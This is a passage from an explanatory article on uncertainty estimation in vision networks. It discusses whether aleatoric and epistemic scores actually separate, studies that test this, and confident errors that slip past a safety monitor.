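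The check works even when the network reports low uncertainty, because it compares the answer with the known shape of the runway. A standard deviation that is too small makes the sum larger. But if the network found the four corners of another rectangle with the same proportions, they would fit together and pass the check.

### Do the two kinds of uncertainty separate?

After the monitor rejects a label, the type of uncertainty might also indicate the cause, with epistemic uncertainty suggesting missing training data and aleatoric uncertainty suggesting noisy or ambiguous input. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system could respond to each type. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, the system should ask a person. If the object is hidden, it should take another picture, because a person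 looking at the same image would do no better.

Both uses require two scores that respond to different things, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that the scores mostly do not. They applied the standard split into expected entropy and mutual information to twelve methods, and on ImageNet the two scores had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but using a related formula, they put that part at no more than 0.45. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", reports that the two kinds of score are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement between human labellers.

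de Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone proves little. If noise and missing data occur together, two accurate scores must be correlated. They therefore changed one cause at a time. Training on between 1% and 100% of the data should change only the epistemic score, and randomly swapping labels should change only the aleatoric one.

The epistemic score passed for an ensemble trained on ImageNet from scratch, with a correlation of 0.97 with errors caused by smaller training sets and 0.02 with errors caused by swapped labels. The aleatoric score failed because it responded to training set size almost as strongly as to swapped labels. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score rose with more data in networks trained from scratch but fell in pre-trained networks. In the pre-trained networks, the epistemic score also followed label noise, with a correlation of 0.985. The ImageNet networks that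 Mucsányi and colleagues tested were also pre-trained, which may explain part of the disagreement.

These experiments measure averages over whole data sets, so they do not show that the split is right for a single image. The formula can also get the split wrong. With two classes, the two scores add up to at most 1 bit, so an image with the highest possible aleatoric score always has an epistemic score of zero, even if it is a blurred picture of an animal that was not in the training data, such as a moose.

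Some later results are more favourable. In Wizgall and colleagues' tests on tables of numbers, the true values of the two uncertainties had an average correlation of 0.42. The two scores from an ensemble were slightly less correlated than this, those from dropout were slightly more correlated, and those from evidential networks had a correlation 0.15 higher. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.048 between two scores for objects tracked in video. This is encouraging, but two scores can be uncorrelated even if neither measures the type of uncertainty it is named after.

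Another approach is to train a separate part of the network for each score. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), one part learns from prediction errors and the other from ambiguity in the labels. The aleatoric score followed disagreement between labellers, and the epistemic score was more sensitive to errors and the amount of data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits epistemic uncertainty by class. Engineers could use this to decide whether to collect more examples of cyclists or of traffic signs.

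A high epistemic score from an ensemble trained from scratch is a reasonable hint that the training data lack similar images. A high aleatoric score is weaker evidence that the image itself is bad, and with pre-trained networks neither score is very reliable. Engineers can test for missing data by adding similar images to the training set and checking whether the epistemic score falls. If it does, that confirms a gap in the data, but the gap may not have caused the original error.

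### Errors with a low score

The dangerous errors in the opening example are the 15 that the monitor accepted. When a network has learned a labelling mistake, like the one about high-visibility jackets, the car does not slow down, and after an accident the logged scores show no sign of missing data or a bad image.

Wizgall and colleagues point out that a model too simple for its task can also be inaccurate while its epistemic score stays low. If engineers fit straight lines to data that follow a curve, the lines will agree closely once there are enough points, but they will all be wrong in the same places.

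Relying on the monitor can also keep engineers from finding the errors it misses. Companies that collect rejected frames for labelling and retraining will see the 35 errors it caught and none of the other 15. Later versions may then make fewer of the errors that already raised alarms but keep making the ones that did not. To find the rest, engineers also have to look at accepted frames. Checking 180 of the 900 at random would reveal three errors on average, but at a more realistic error rate of one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 frames to find as many. Comparing the network's label with radar, a map or a later and closer view of the same object needs no human labels, and it can flag a confident mistake as long as the other source does not lead to the same mistake.
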